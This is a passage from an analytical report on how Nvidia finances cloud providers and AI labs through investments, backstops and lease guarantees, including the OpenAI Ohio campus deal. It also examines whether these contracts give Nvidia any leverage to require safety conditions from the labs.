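Nvidia used similar methods with other neoclouds, in different combinations. Its treatment of Nebius, an Amsterdam company formed from the international business of the Russian internet group Yandex, is closest to its treatment of CoreWeave. Nvidia joined a $700 million Nebius share sale in December 2024 and committed $2 billion to the company in March 2026. Nebius also gets new hardware early. In August 2026 Nvidia named Nebius and CoreWeave, alongside the much larger buyers Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as companies that already had Vera Rubin racks running, though the list doesn't show who ordered first.

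Politics played a larger part at Nscale, a young British company. Nvidia announced a £500 million investment in September 2025, while the British government was seeking more domestic computing capacity. Such a government might help the company with permits and power, and it would also have its own views about which tenants should get priority.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to spend about $1.5 billion over several years renting some 18,000 Nvidia GPUs from Lambda, a neocloud in California. Nvidia promised Lambda rent from the start, whereas under its backstop for CoreWeave it pays only for capacity that other customers leave unused. The Lambda arrangement gives the neocloud more certainty but costs Nvidia more if it has no use for the machines.

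IREN, founded in Australia to mine bitcoin, already controlled large sites with power. In May 2026 it gave Nvidia a five-year right to buy up to about $2.1 billion of its shares at a fixed price. Nvidia could wait to see whether the shares rose in value before paying for them, so it took less risk than it had in buying CoreWeave's shares outright.

### From single deals to a standard contract

By the summer of 2026 Nvidia had made the backstop almost a standard product. It reported $36 billion of "AI cloud agreements" in its July-quarter filing, with payments due to begin in fiscal 2028. Under these agreements, the neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to buying cloud services from the neocloud. But the neocloud may stop serving Nvidia at any time and sell the capacity to someone else at a better price. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers take up the capacity, and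 under certain conditions Nvidia gets a share of the revenue from those customers.

For the neocloud, this works like a put option, the right to sell at an agreed price if the market offers less. Nvidia accepts the risk of a weak market in return for the equipment sale and perhaps some of the later rent. Nvidia cannot rely on the capacity for its own research, because the neocloud can withdraw it when demand is strong.

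Nvidia also guaranteed some neoclouds' data center leases, with a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion in July. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia's guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion in a quarter. Excluding the $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio leases, the total had therefore grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

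In November Nvidia said its commitments to neoclouds take effect only once the neocloud has secured its financing and deployed capacity that works and that Nvidia accepts. Kress, then interim chief executive, promised to be "disciplined and selective" about further support.

These conditions leave the construction risk with the neocloud and its lenders. If a building is two years late or a cooling system fails its tests, Nvidia does not yet owe anything for the capacity. The lender must decide whether to advance money against a promise that binds Nvidia only after the money is spent. That should make lenders check the builder more carefully, but the conditions also mean that Nvidia may never have to pay on a large headline commitment.

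Nvidia's lease and cloud commitments rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the same quarter. Not all of this supports neoclouds, because Nvidia wants some of the capacity for itself. The July figure of $74 billion matches the sum of three items in Nvidia's accounts: $29 billion of cloud services for its own research and development, $25 billion of data center leases for its own use, and $20 billion of leases that it expects to pass on to other companies. It therefore seems to exclude the $36 billion of AI cloud agreements. Commitments for the research and development cloud services had already grown from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion by November 2025, according to Nvidia.

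### Wider access or dependent buyers

Nvidia's supporters can point to real competition among cloud companies, which gave a lab that one of them turned away more places to go. OpenAI signed a contract worth up to $11.55 billion with CoreWeave in early 2025, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's cloud. Jane Street, a trading firm, paid CoreWeave $100 million in 2025 and $221 million in the first three months of 2026. Without Nvidia's early orders and investment, CoreWeave might have been too small to serve either customer.

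Smaller customers seem to have gained less. Microsoft, itself a hyperscaler, was CoreWeave's largest customer in both 2023 and 2024, so it was using much of the capacity that was supposed to offer an alternative to hyperscalers. In August 2024 a Magnetar fund paid CoreWeave a deposit of about $230 million toward computing for the startups in the fund's portfolio. By the end of March 2026 none of those startups had used any of it. The reason may lie more in that fund's terms than in startups' general situation, but the unused deposit gives little support to the idea that access widened.

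Nvidia's sales have shifted only modestly away from hyperscalers. Revenue from the group that includes neoclouds, industrial companies and governments grew by 138% in the year to the July quarter, while revenue from hyperscalers grew by 102%. The first group's share of data center revenue rose from 41% to 45%. In August, Estrada reported that Kress said about half of the data center business came from beyond the hyperscalers, slightly more than these figures show. Some neocloud capacity also goes back to hyperscalers, so the 45% share overstates how far access has spread.

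The evidence that CoreWeave depends on Nvidia is stronger. CoreWeave's fleet consists entirely of Nvidia GPUs, and its loans depend on the value of those GPUs. It hopes to use Nvidia's credit to get its next buildings. If Nvidia delayed a large delivery, CoreWeave might miss dates in its customer contracts and have less rental income to repay its debts. A hyperscaler in the same position could serve some customers with its own chips and pay its bills with income from other businesses.

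Nvidia did not create all of this dependence. Customers ask for its chips because their software runs well on them, and some smaller cloud companies buy from AMD. CoreWeave no longer relies on Nvidia as a customer. Nvidia paid it $60 million for services in the first quarter of 2026, when CoreWeave's quarterly revenue was rising toward $2.6 billion. CoreWeave's backlog of signed orders reached $104 billion by August. With that much demand, it could probably fill its existing racks without Nvidia's backstop, though it would still need Nvidia for new ones.

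Both readings are partly right. Nvidia gave large cloud customers more choice of provider, but most of those providers buy their chips from Nvidia. The added choice helps a lab looking for somewhere to train, as long as Nvidia is willing to supply everyone. If Nvidia wanted to keep chips from a particular lab, it would find a neocloud easier to pressure than Microsoft or Google. It would also have a reason to hesitate, because the backstop could make Nvidia pay for the capacity that the lab left unused.

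### What the contracts require of tenants

None of the disclosed terms concerns what a neocloud's tenants train, or requires tenants to test a model for dangerous abilities or protect it from theft. The CoreWeave backstop depends on delivery and availability. The conditions Nvidia set out in November concern financing and working equipment, and when Nvidia accepts a data center, it checks the hardware. Unpublished parts of the contracts could contain such terms, but neither Nvidia nor CoreWeave has told investors about any.

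Lenders have shown that contracts can control a neocloud's conduct in some detail. CoreWeave's March 2026 loan limits the subsidiary's borrowing, investments and asset sales. It requires the subsidiary to keep enough cash for about three months of payments and operating costs, and to hedge at least 95% of its expected floating-rate debt against higher interest rates. It also sets rules for hedging electricity costs. These terms protect repayment, and lenders have had no similar financial reason to ask what a tenant's model can do.

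CoreWeave discussed its customers' use of AI in its prospectus as a risk to its business. It warned that controversial uses could damage its reputation, and that new rules, including limits on total computing use, could delay its customers' products and reduce demand for its services.

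## Nvidia's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral

Nvidia also buys shares directly in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, which train their models on its chips. It has promised OpenAI far more than the other three combined. In November 2025 Huang defended these investments as a way to make sure Nvidia's chips ran all the top models. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," he said (Fortune, 2025).

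Nvidia does not publish what it has paid each lab. According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), it spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. The total in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) implies that it spent about $16 billion more in the October quarter. These totals also include investments in neoclouds and other companies, so they only set an upper limit on what any one lab received.

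### OpenAI and the $100 billion letter

Nvidia first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. Press reports put Nvidia's investment at about $100 million. The companies announced no purchase commitment, board seat or board observer in return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said under oath that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made non-passive investments in competitors. It is not public whether Nvidia ever had such access, or lost it by investing in xAI in December 2024.

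On 22 September 2025 the two companies announced a plan about a thousand times larger, in a letter of intent, which is usually not binding. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed them. (Companies measure large data centers by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) The first gigawatt, of Vera Rubin systems, would start running in the second half of 2026.

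According to press reports, Nvidia would invest in OpenAI in ten installments of $10 billion each. It would pay the first soon after the companies signed a final contract and the rest as more gigawatts of computing capacity came into service, buying shares each time at OpenAI's latest valuation. Reuters reported that the shares would be non-voting. OpenAI agreed to treat Nvidia as a "preferred" partner for computing and networking, which left OpenAI free to buy from other suppliers.

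Nvidia now expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from equipping a 4.25-gigawatt site once, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At similar prices, each $10 billion installment that Nvidia invested would have come with about four times as much in sales.

Nvidia would have paid OpenAI in installments as OpenAI installed hardware. The amount would have been the same whether OpenAI used a cluster to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run safety tests. But if OpenAI had postponed a data center because it doubted it could control its next model, it would also have postponed Nvidia's payment.

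Nvidia warned investors in November 2025 that it might never reach a final agreement with OpenAI. The companies did not complete the deal on those terms.

### The $30 billion share purchase

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion in a round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Amazon promised $50 billion and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, $30 billion. The Financial Times had described Nvidia's investment as a replacement for the unfinished $100 billion plan, and CNBC had reported that the new investment did not depend on deployment milestones. Huang said the following week that investing $100 billion was probably "not in the cards", and that the $30 billion round might be Nvidia's last chance to invest before OpenAI went public.

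OpenAI said it still planned to use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference (running finished models) and 2 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems for training. Much of the $30 billion could therefore return to Nvidia. But if CNBC was right, OpenAI no longer had to finish a data center to get the money.

Nvidia probably paid OpenAI the $30 billion in stages. Its net additions to private shareholdings were about $17.9 billion in the quarter that ended in April and $13.1 billion in the next, so it cannot have paid the full amount by April unless it sold a lot of other private shares that quarter. At the end of July, Nvidia still had $25 billion of promised investments to make in AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, subject to conditions, with $18 billion due by January 2027. It did not say how much of this was for OpenAI.

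### The Ohio lease guarantee

In late July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data center campus in southern Ohio. Nvidia was also considering a separate arrangement to finance $350 billion of chips. Its shares fell about 4.5% the next day. According to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, the cost of insuring Nvidia's bonds against default made its largest jump within a day since the insurance began trading actively in November.

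By mid-August Nvidia was proposing to back only half the campus at first. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, cited the Journal's report that Nvidia made the change because investors were worried about its exposure. The backstop Nvidia signed on 17 August was capped at $105 billion. Most of the reduction came from covering fewer buildings. If the original $250 billion was for all 8 gigawatts of planned computing, the amount fell from about $31 billion per gigawatt to about $25 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia kept an option to back the other half later.

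Dina described the $350 billion for chips as money that Nvidia would help arrange but not guarantee outright. In August Nvidia also announced preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock and four other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Those agreements are for Nvidia's customers in general and don't commit any of the money to OpenAI.

SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, will build and own the campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. An OpenAI affiliate will lease the data centers for 20 years. The guarantees cover nine of them, with a combined 4.25 gigawatts for computing equipment. The first 800 megawatts were expected in 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Nvidia also agreed to buy $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares. OpenAI and SoftBank had put in $1 billion a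 few months earlier, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026).

OpenAI lacks the investment-grade credit rating that many cautious lenders require, and SB Energy has to borrow heavily before OpenAI pays any rent. Nvidia's guarantee should let SB Energy borrow more cheaply.

In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, its public defense of the deal, Nvidia said its Ohio guarantee supports defined portions of OpenAI's lease and power payments as well as the value of the site. Some accounts describe the guarantee as covering only the buildings. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compared it to a car lease in which a third party promises that the car will still be worth a certain amount when the driver stops paying. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out the support for OpenAI's lease and power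 payments.

### What happens if OpenAI stops paying

Nvidia attached a template of the contract to its July-quarter filing, with many figures and some whole clauses removed. Each data center has its own guarantee, which takes effect when the lease begins. As with its neocloud commitments, Nvidia owes nothing for lost value until the building is ready for use.

Nvidia's obligation can arise only if the OpenAI tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments beyond the grace period. In either case, SB Energy must also be entitled to end the lease and intend to do so. SB Energy must warn Nvidia before ending the lease, and Nvidia can pay the arrears to keep the lease in force.

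If Nvidia does not rescue the lease, it gets a period to verify the default, during which it pays certain costs. It can then take over the lease or name another company to do so. It can also require SB Energy to look for a new tenant or put the building up for sale, let the lease end, or delay the decision for up to a year while it keeps paying. SB Energy must try to collect from the tenant's insurers and parent company at the same time, and whatever it recovers reduces Nvidia's liability.

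Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed that one building will be worth at least $10 billion, and OpenAI defaults in the sixth year, when the guaranteed minimum has fallen to $8 billion. (These figures are invented, and Nvidia removed the real formula from the published contract.) If SB Energy sells the building for $6 billion and collects $500 million from insurers, Nvidia pays the remaining $1.5 billion. If demand for AI data centers has collapsed and the building sells for only $2 billion, Nvidia pays $5.5 billion after the same insurance payment.

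Nvidia could then try to recover its money from OpenAI, which Dina reported had agreed to repay anything Nvidia paid out. That promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. Nvidia relies more on finding another tenant, and argues that many companies could use a site full of its equipment.

Nvidia's exposure will grow as the buildings open, then shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating or provides a suitable bank guarantee. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), but none of the Ohio buildings was due to open before 2028.

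As with a neocloud's take-or-pay contracts, a pause in training would not trigger the guarantee as long as OpenAI kept paying the rent.

### What Nvidia gets in Ohio

In exchange, the contract requires the buildings to use Nvidia's designs for AI computing equipment exclusively for at least 20 years after the lease begins. Nvidia told investors there were "limited exceptions" but did not say what they were. The analyst firm Futurum observed in *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* that the deal shut AMD and Broadcom, another chip supplier, out of the largest campus in OpenAI's plans.

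Nvidia expects to sell several generations of equipment to the site, because GPUs go out of date much faster than buildings. The first generation alone could bring in more revenue than the $105 billion Nvidia has guaranteed. Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030, including those in Ohio. That would rise to about 16 gigawatts, worth roughly $600 billion, if Nvidia extended its support to the whole campus.

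OpenAI's obligation to use Nvidia's chips exclusively could outlast Nvidia's guarantee. OpenAI might earn a good credit rating in 2032, which would release Nvidia from the guarantee, but the hardware clause sets its own 20-year period. The published contract does not make clear whether that clause would survive the release, and Nvidia removed the text that follows it.

SB Energy and the tenant also need Nvidia's written consent to amend the lease or the related power agreements, though this does not let Nvidia add terms of its own. If they make a change without consent, Nvidia is not responsible for the consequences.

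Nvidia's employees may enter the site to inspect, remove or sell equipment that Nvidia owns there. The published contract gives them no right to examine OpenAI's models or see how it uses the chips.

Nvidia has more bargaining power over the second half of the campus than over the first. It can choose whether to guarantee another 3.8 gigawatts, a decision it describes as entirely its own. Before agreeing, it could ask OpenAI for a new condition, such as one on safety. Asking for a new condition on the first half would mean reopening a signed contract.

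### Anthropic and the Azure commitment

Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic announced a deal on 18 November 2025 in which Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity on Microsoft's Azure, powered by Nvidia systems. Anthropic could also contract for more capacity, up to 1 gigawatt.

The deal also began joint engineering work between Nvidia and Anthropic, which had relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips. The engineers would adapt Anthropic's Claude models to Nvidia's hardware and help design future Nvidia chips.

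Anthropic made its $30 billion purchase commitment to Microsoft, so Microsoft would have the obvious claim if Anthropic bought less than it promised. The companies announced no such rights for Nvidia, though they may have given it some in an unpublished contract.

Nvidia has promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but nobody has published the exact amount it has paid or what determines how much it must invest. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation and said the round included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had promised. Huang said in March that he expected the $10 billion to be Nvidia's last investment in Anthropic.

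Nvidia may also support Anthropic's data centers in other ways. Between August and November 2026, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars in credit support for a data center that Nscale planned for Anthropic. This would resemble the Ohio arrangement, but the deal was only a possibility and its terms could still change.

### xAI, its chip vehicle and SpaceX

Nvidia first invested in xAI in December 2024, in a $6 billion round that also included AMD. Neither chip company announced how much it had invested. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that xAI planned to raise $20 billion, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia.

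That plan used a special purpose vehicle, a company that investors create for a single deal. The vehicle would raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders and borrow up to $12.5 billion to buy Nvidia GPUs, which it would rent to xAI for five years. The GPUs would secure the debt, as GPUs do in CoreWeave's loans. xAI would get a large cluster without putting all of the debt on its own books.

In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo described one such vehicle, Valor Compute Infrastructure. It would buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 systems, and lease it to an xAI subsidiary. Apollo named Nvidia as one of the vehicle's main investors, so Nvidia partly owned both the company buying its chips and the lab renting them. Nvidia has not published how much it invested in the vehicle. Its stake may be part of the $3.3 billion of investments in infrastructure financiers that Nvidia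 reported in July.

xAI completed a $20 billion funding round the same month, naming Nvidia as a strategic investor. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in February by exchanging its own shares for xAI's, so Nvidia became a SpaceX shareholder.

SpaceX shares have since begun trading publicly. Nvidia included SpaceX in its August 2026 Form 13F, a quarterly filing in which large investors must list their shareholdings in companies traded on American exchanges. Dina reported that the value of Nvidia's stakes in SpaceX and Intel had swung by $20 billion. In the July quarter, Nvidia moved $12.3 billion of private investments into other categories, mainly because the companies' shares had started trading. SpaceX may account for much of that amount, but Nvidia did not name the companies.

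Nvidia's investment now depends less on any one xAI training run, because SpaceX also earns money from launches and satellite internet. Once any restrictions on early shareholders end, Nvidia's shares will also be easier to sell than shares in a private lab. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is still a customer. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that the lab would use its Vera processors, which work alongside GPUs.

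Nvidia has not announced a seat on SpaceX's board or any right to approve xAI's training plans. It also has not disclosed whether it kept special rights from its original investments.

### Mistral

Mistral, a French lab, is the smallest of the four. Nvidia took part in its €600 million funding round in June 2024 and its €1.7 billion round in September 2025, which valued the company at €11.7 billion. The amounts Nvidia promised and paid in each round are undisclosed.

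Nvidia has also helped Mistral develop models. The two companies released Mistral NeMo, a small open model, in July 2024 after training it on about 3,000 H100 GPUs in Nvidia's cloud service. In March 2026 they announced that they would develop another model together. Nvidia's engineers therefore see more of Mistral's model development than an ordinary supplier's engineers would.

Mistral announced in June 2025 that it would build its own computing service near Paris, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from banks to help pay for a data center there with 13,800 Nvidia GPUs. Those GPUs are less than 1% of the 1.5 million per generation that Nvidia expects the first half of the Ohio campus to hold.

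Neither Mistral nor Nvidia has announced a contract that ties Nvidia's investment to Mistral's purchase of these chips. Mistral may simply have wanted them. Mistral raised the money for this data center from banks, so Nvidia would have less reason to demand control over the building than it had in Ohio.

A supplier can get a formal role in an AI lab by investing in it. In Mistral's 2025 funding round, ASML, a Dutch maker of chip manufacturing machines, invested €1.3 billion and got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which advises the company. Any voting, observer or information rights that Nvidia obtained have not been disclosed.

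### Votes, board seats and information

None of these deals appears to give Nvidia much formal power over a lab. Neither Nvidia nor any of the four labs has announced that Nvidia holds a board seat, an observer's seat or a veto over a training run. Nvidia could still have such rights, because private companies rarely publish their shareholder agreements.

Nvidia's $30 billion would buy between 3% and 4% of OpenAI at the February 2026 valuation. OpenAI has not said whether these shares carry votes. Even if they do, Nvidia could not use them to elect a director, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors.

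In February, $10 billion would have bought less than 3% of Anthropic. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of its directors. Google's investment suggests that Anthropic can sell a large stake without giving up much control. The New York Times reported in 2025, citing court documents, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Nvidia's terms could differ.

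Judging by its accounts, Nvidia probably did not think that it had significant influence over the private labs it owned shares in. Under American accounting rules, an investor that can significantly influence a company normally reports a share of its profits and losses. Nvidia accounted for its $3.3 billion of investments in infrastructure financiers this way in July, but not for its other private holdings. This evidence is limited because the rules can exempt some preferred shares, which startups often sell to investors.

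Nvidia can get information about an AI lab more easily than it can get voting power in one. When Nvidia's engineers work with a lab on future chips, they can learn how large the lab's clusters will be and what kinds of models it expects to run, but they would not necessarily learn whether a model had passed a safety test.

When Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, it said it had gained "rare access" to the lab's closely guarded research, Axios reported in July 2026. Nvidia has made no similar statement about its investments in the four larger labs. Each of those labs has a reason to limit what Nvidia learns, because Nvidia also owns shares in its competitors.

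### What the terms reward

The deals depend on different things, and several of the most important terms are not public.

| Deal | What Nvidia's money depends on | What the lab agreed or planned to use | Nvidia's known rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI letter, 2025 (not completed) | Gigawatts deployed | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | Non-voting shares, according to Reuters |
| OpenAI shares, 2026 | No deployment milestones, according to CNBC | 5 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity | Shares; votes undisclosed |
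| Ohio guarantee, 2026 | OpenAI defaulting on a usable building | Nvidia hardware for 20 years, with limited exceptions | Consent to lease changes; choice of remedies after a default |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Undisclosed | $30 billion of Azure computing | Shares; votes undisclosed |
| xAI, 2024 to 2026 | Undisclosed | Five-year lease of Nvidia GPUs | SpaceX shares; special rights undisclosed |
| Mistral, 2024 and 2025 | Undisclosed | No purchase requirement announced | Shares; votes undisclosed |

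Under the 2025 letter, OpenAI would have received money for expanding quickly. Under the Ohio guarantee, OpenAI gets help with its lease and must use Nvidia's equipment, but Nvidia pays it nothing extra for finishing a building early or training a model sooner. The guarantee therefore puts less direct pressure on OpenAI to hurry, though it commits the company to Nvidia for much longer.

Nvidia still benefits if OpenAI keeps growing. It makes money in Ohio when OpenAI fills the buildings and later replaces old chips with new ones. One canceled training run might not affect OpenAI's decision to do either, but a long slowdown could affect both and make OpenAI more likely to default. Nvidia's shares in OpenAI would probably lose value in a long slowdown too.

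Kress also explained the investments in commercial terms. In August 2026 she told investors to judge them by the strength of the partners' demand, the business they created for Nvidia, their use of its platform and the return on its shares, according to Fortune (2026). Her measures did not include the safety of the labs' models. She said the risk to Nvidia was limited.

Investors can attach conditions to their money that go beyond hardware. In the February 2026 round, Amazon paid OpenAI $15 billion up front and withheld another $35 billion until certain conditions were met. The Information reported that these might include a public share sale or the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people. Nvidia could in principle have withheld money until OpenAI completed a safety test.

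There is no sign that Nvidia required the AI companies it invested in to test their models for dangerous abilities or protect them from theft. The companies' announcements of the 2025 OpenAI letter and the Anthropic deal covered money, computing capacity and technical cooperation, but included no such requirement. Nvidia (2026) announced the Ohio deal with details about jobs, energy and an $80 million community fund, but didn't mention one either.

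The published Ohio contract contains no term on model testing or model security. Nvidia redacted parts of it but said the omitted information was not material, or not important enough to affect investors' decisions. A clause that let Nvidia withdraw $105 billion of support after a failed safety test would probably be material, so the redacted text is unlikely to include one. The contract also refers to a separate letter agreement between Nvidia and a company whose name Nvidia redacted. That letter is not in the filing and could contain other promises.

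Under the contract, the OpenAI tenant must pay to replace Nvidia's equipment at the site if it is lost or damaged, unless Nvidia's staff caused the loss. The published text has no similar rule for a stolen model.

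## Adding up Nvidia's exposure and what refusing a customer would cost

Nvidia could lose money on labs and neoclouds in several ways, and published totals often combine them. The shares it owns can fall in value at any time, but a guarantee costs it nothing unless a tenant defaults. The relevant figure for a safety condition is how much Nvidia would lose by refusing chips to one lab.

### What Nvidia owns and has promised

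The figures in this table for Nvidia's shareholdings and the shares it has promised to buy come from its filing for the July quarter. The other figures come from its November results.

| Type of exposure | Amount | As of | How Nvidia could lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed shares it owns | $47.7 billion | July | Share prices fall |
| Private shares it owns | $47.9 billion | July | The companies lose value or fail |
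| Stakes in infrastructure financiers | $3.3 billion | July | Their investments lose value |
| Shares it has promised to buy | $25 billion | July | The shares are worth less than it pays |
| Guarantees | $118 billion at most | October | A tenant or borrower defaults |
| Commitments to neoclouds | $32 billion | October | Other customers leave capacity unused |
| Other cloud services and data center leases | $102 billion | October | It has no use for the capacity, or cannot pass on a lease |

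The rows add up to about $376 billion, but Nvidia could not plausibly lose that much. International Business Times described the $118 billion as a maximum, and Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October. Nvidia wants much of the capacity in the last row for its own engineers. Its commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion, which may be a good sign, because they shrink as other customers rent the capacity.

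The table leaves out the $390 billion that Nvidia has committed to suppliers, because none of that money supports a customer. Shilov's total of $540 billion for suppliers and customers seems to consist of those supply commitments, the guarantees and the neocloud commitments, which add up to exactly that amount. Almost three-quarters of it is therefore for memory, factories and other supplies, and Nvidia may still owe much of that money even if its customers stop buying.

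Two values for Nvidia's share portfolio circulated after the August filing, $90.7 billion and about $99 billion, and both fit the accounts. The lower one matches the $47.9 billion of private shares plus the $42.8 billion of listed shares that Nvidia counts as current assets. It leaves out $5.0 billion of listed shares that Nvidia can't freely sell until December 2027 and the $3.3 billion in infrastructure financiers. Adding those gives about $99 billion. The higher figure is a better measure of what Nvidia owns, but it overstates Nvidia's stakes in labs because it also includes companies such as Intel and CoreWeave.

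Nvidia could not sell all of these shares quickly. In July, $36.9 billion of its listed holdings were under short-term lock-ups, which stop an investor from selling for a set period. Changes in the value of its holdings also affect its reported profit. Gains on shares contributed $23.7 billion in the six months to July, about a sixth of Nvidia's profit before tax. Osmonbekov reported that the net gain in the October quarter was only $1.8 billion, after a $1 billion loss on private holdings.

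The guarantees may grow a good deal. In August 2026 Kress told investors that Nvidia would give "selective credit enhancement" for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing at a second frontier lab, which she did not name (transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). At the Ohio rate of about $25 billion per gigawatt, this could add almost $50 billion, though Nvidia may offer less generous terms. The total guaranteed rose by only $9.5 billion in the following quarter, so most of any such support was not yet included.

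### Checking Kress's figures for the labs

On the same call, Kress said that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. That figure is barely consistent with Nvidia's accounts. At the end of July, Nvidia held private shares that had cost it about $39 billion. In the previous six months, it had reclassified another $12.7 billion of private holdings, mostly as listed shares. Together, these come to about $52 billion for private companies of every kind, including neoclouds. Kress may have been using a broad definition of a frontier lab, or including money that Nvidia paid in August or had only promised.

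Kress called the investment a small fraction of the free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) that Nvidia expected over the same period, which she did not specify. In the six months to July, Nvidia had about $70 billion of free cash flow and spent about 60% as much, $42.4 billion, on shares of all kinds. Her description would fit better over several years.

She also expected roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next year to come from labs that Nvidia would support with its own money or credit. The other chips, she said, would go to customers that have investment-grade credit or the backing of a company that does. A lab that rents from Microsoft could be in this second group, so labs as a whole will probably use more than a quarter of Nvidia's output.

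Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion, including its forecast for the final quarter. If revenue then grows by 75%, as Nvidia predicted in November, the labs it supports would account for about $185 billion in fiscal 2028, a quarter of the total.

### The dispute over circular financing

James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that a real cynic could accuse Nvidia of generating its own demand. He also warned that Nvidia is "double exposed". If AI spending falls, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its shares in the companies that use them will lose value.

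Critics often compare Nvidia with the companies that sold telephone and internet equipment around 2000. Lucent, Nortel and others lent money to young telecom carriers, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Sales looked strong until the carriers could no longer raise money elsewhere. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, one of these carriers. In 2001 Lucent declined to advance more, and Winstar went bankrupt and sued, blaming Lucent for its collapse. Lucent lost a customer and money it had lent, and other suppliers that finance their customers may face similar losses if they later turn one down.

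In August, Kress acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing" but said Nvidia disagreed. She said the labs have plenty of customers and mainly lack the credit to build for them. On the neocloud deals, she said that Nvidia was not making loans and that independent investors judged each project on its merits. Nvidia can also point out that it owns only minority stakes, such as its 3% to 4% of OpenAI, so it cannot order these companies to buy its chips.

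The size of Nvidia's stakes is good evidence against the suspicion that it controls its buyers, but critics mostly ask whether the buyers could pay without its help. The amounts support Nvidia's position on that question. If the labs spent all of the nearly $50 billion from Nvidia on its products in fiscal 2028, it would cover about 27% of the revenue Nvidia expects from the labs it supports, and 7% of its total revenue. The rest would have to come from the labs' customers, other investors and lenders. Kress said venture capital funds had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding goes to computing.

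But some of that outside money depends on Nvidia. A bank that lends to SB Energy because Nvidia has guaranteed OpenAI's lease is relying on that guarantee rather than on its own judgment that OpenAI will pay. The $50 billion therefore understates how much Nvidia contributes to demand for its own chips, and nobody outside the deals can say by how much.

Nvidia is also in better shape than the telecom suppliers were. In July it had $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities against $33.4 billion of debt, $25 billion of which it had borrowed in June. Carriers in 2000 had laid far more fiber than their traffic needed, whereas Kress said in August that every cloud Nvidia served was fully using its Nvidia chips. The November reports of unsold servers make that claim less reassuring. For now the telecom comparison looks too gloomy, but Kisner's point about double exposure holds, and Nvidia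 would bring both losses on itself if it cut off a lab it had invested in.

### The cost of one refusal

If Nvidia refused to supply a lab, it would lose its profit on any chips it could not sell to someone else. Its shares in the lab might fall in value, and the lab might become more likely to default on a lease that Nvidia has guaranteed. As a formula:

Cost = (value of chips withheld × gross margin × share not resold) + fall in the value of the stake + (rise in the chance of default × guarantee in force)

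Suppose Nvidia holds a $30 billion stake in a lab, has guaranteed $105 billion of its leases, and withholds $10 billion of chips from it. The stake and the guarantee resemble Nvidia's position in OpenAI, but the refusal and its effects are invented. Kress put Nvidia's revenue from Vera Rubin systems at about $40 billion per gigawatt, so $10 billion would buy about a quarter of a gigawatt. Based on the plans for Ohio, that is nearly 90,000 GPUs, enough for a very large training run.

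With a gross margin of 75%, the chips would earn Nvidia $7.5 billion in gross profit. If it resells 95% of them at the same price, it loses 5% of that profit, or about $0.4 billion. If the lab's value falls by 10%, Nvidia's stake loses $3 billion. If the lab's chance of defaulting rises by two percentage points, the expected cost of the guarantee rises by up to $2.1 billion. The total is up to about $5.5 billion.

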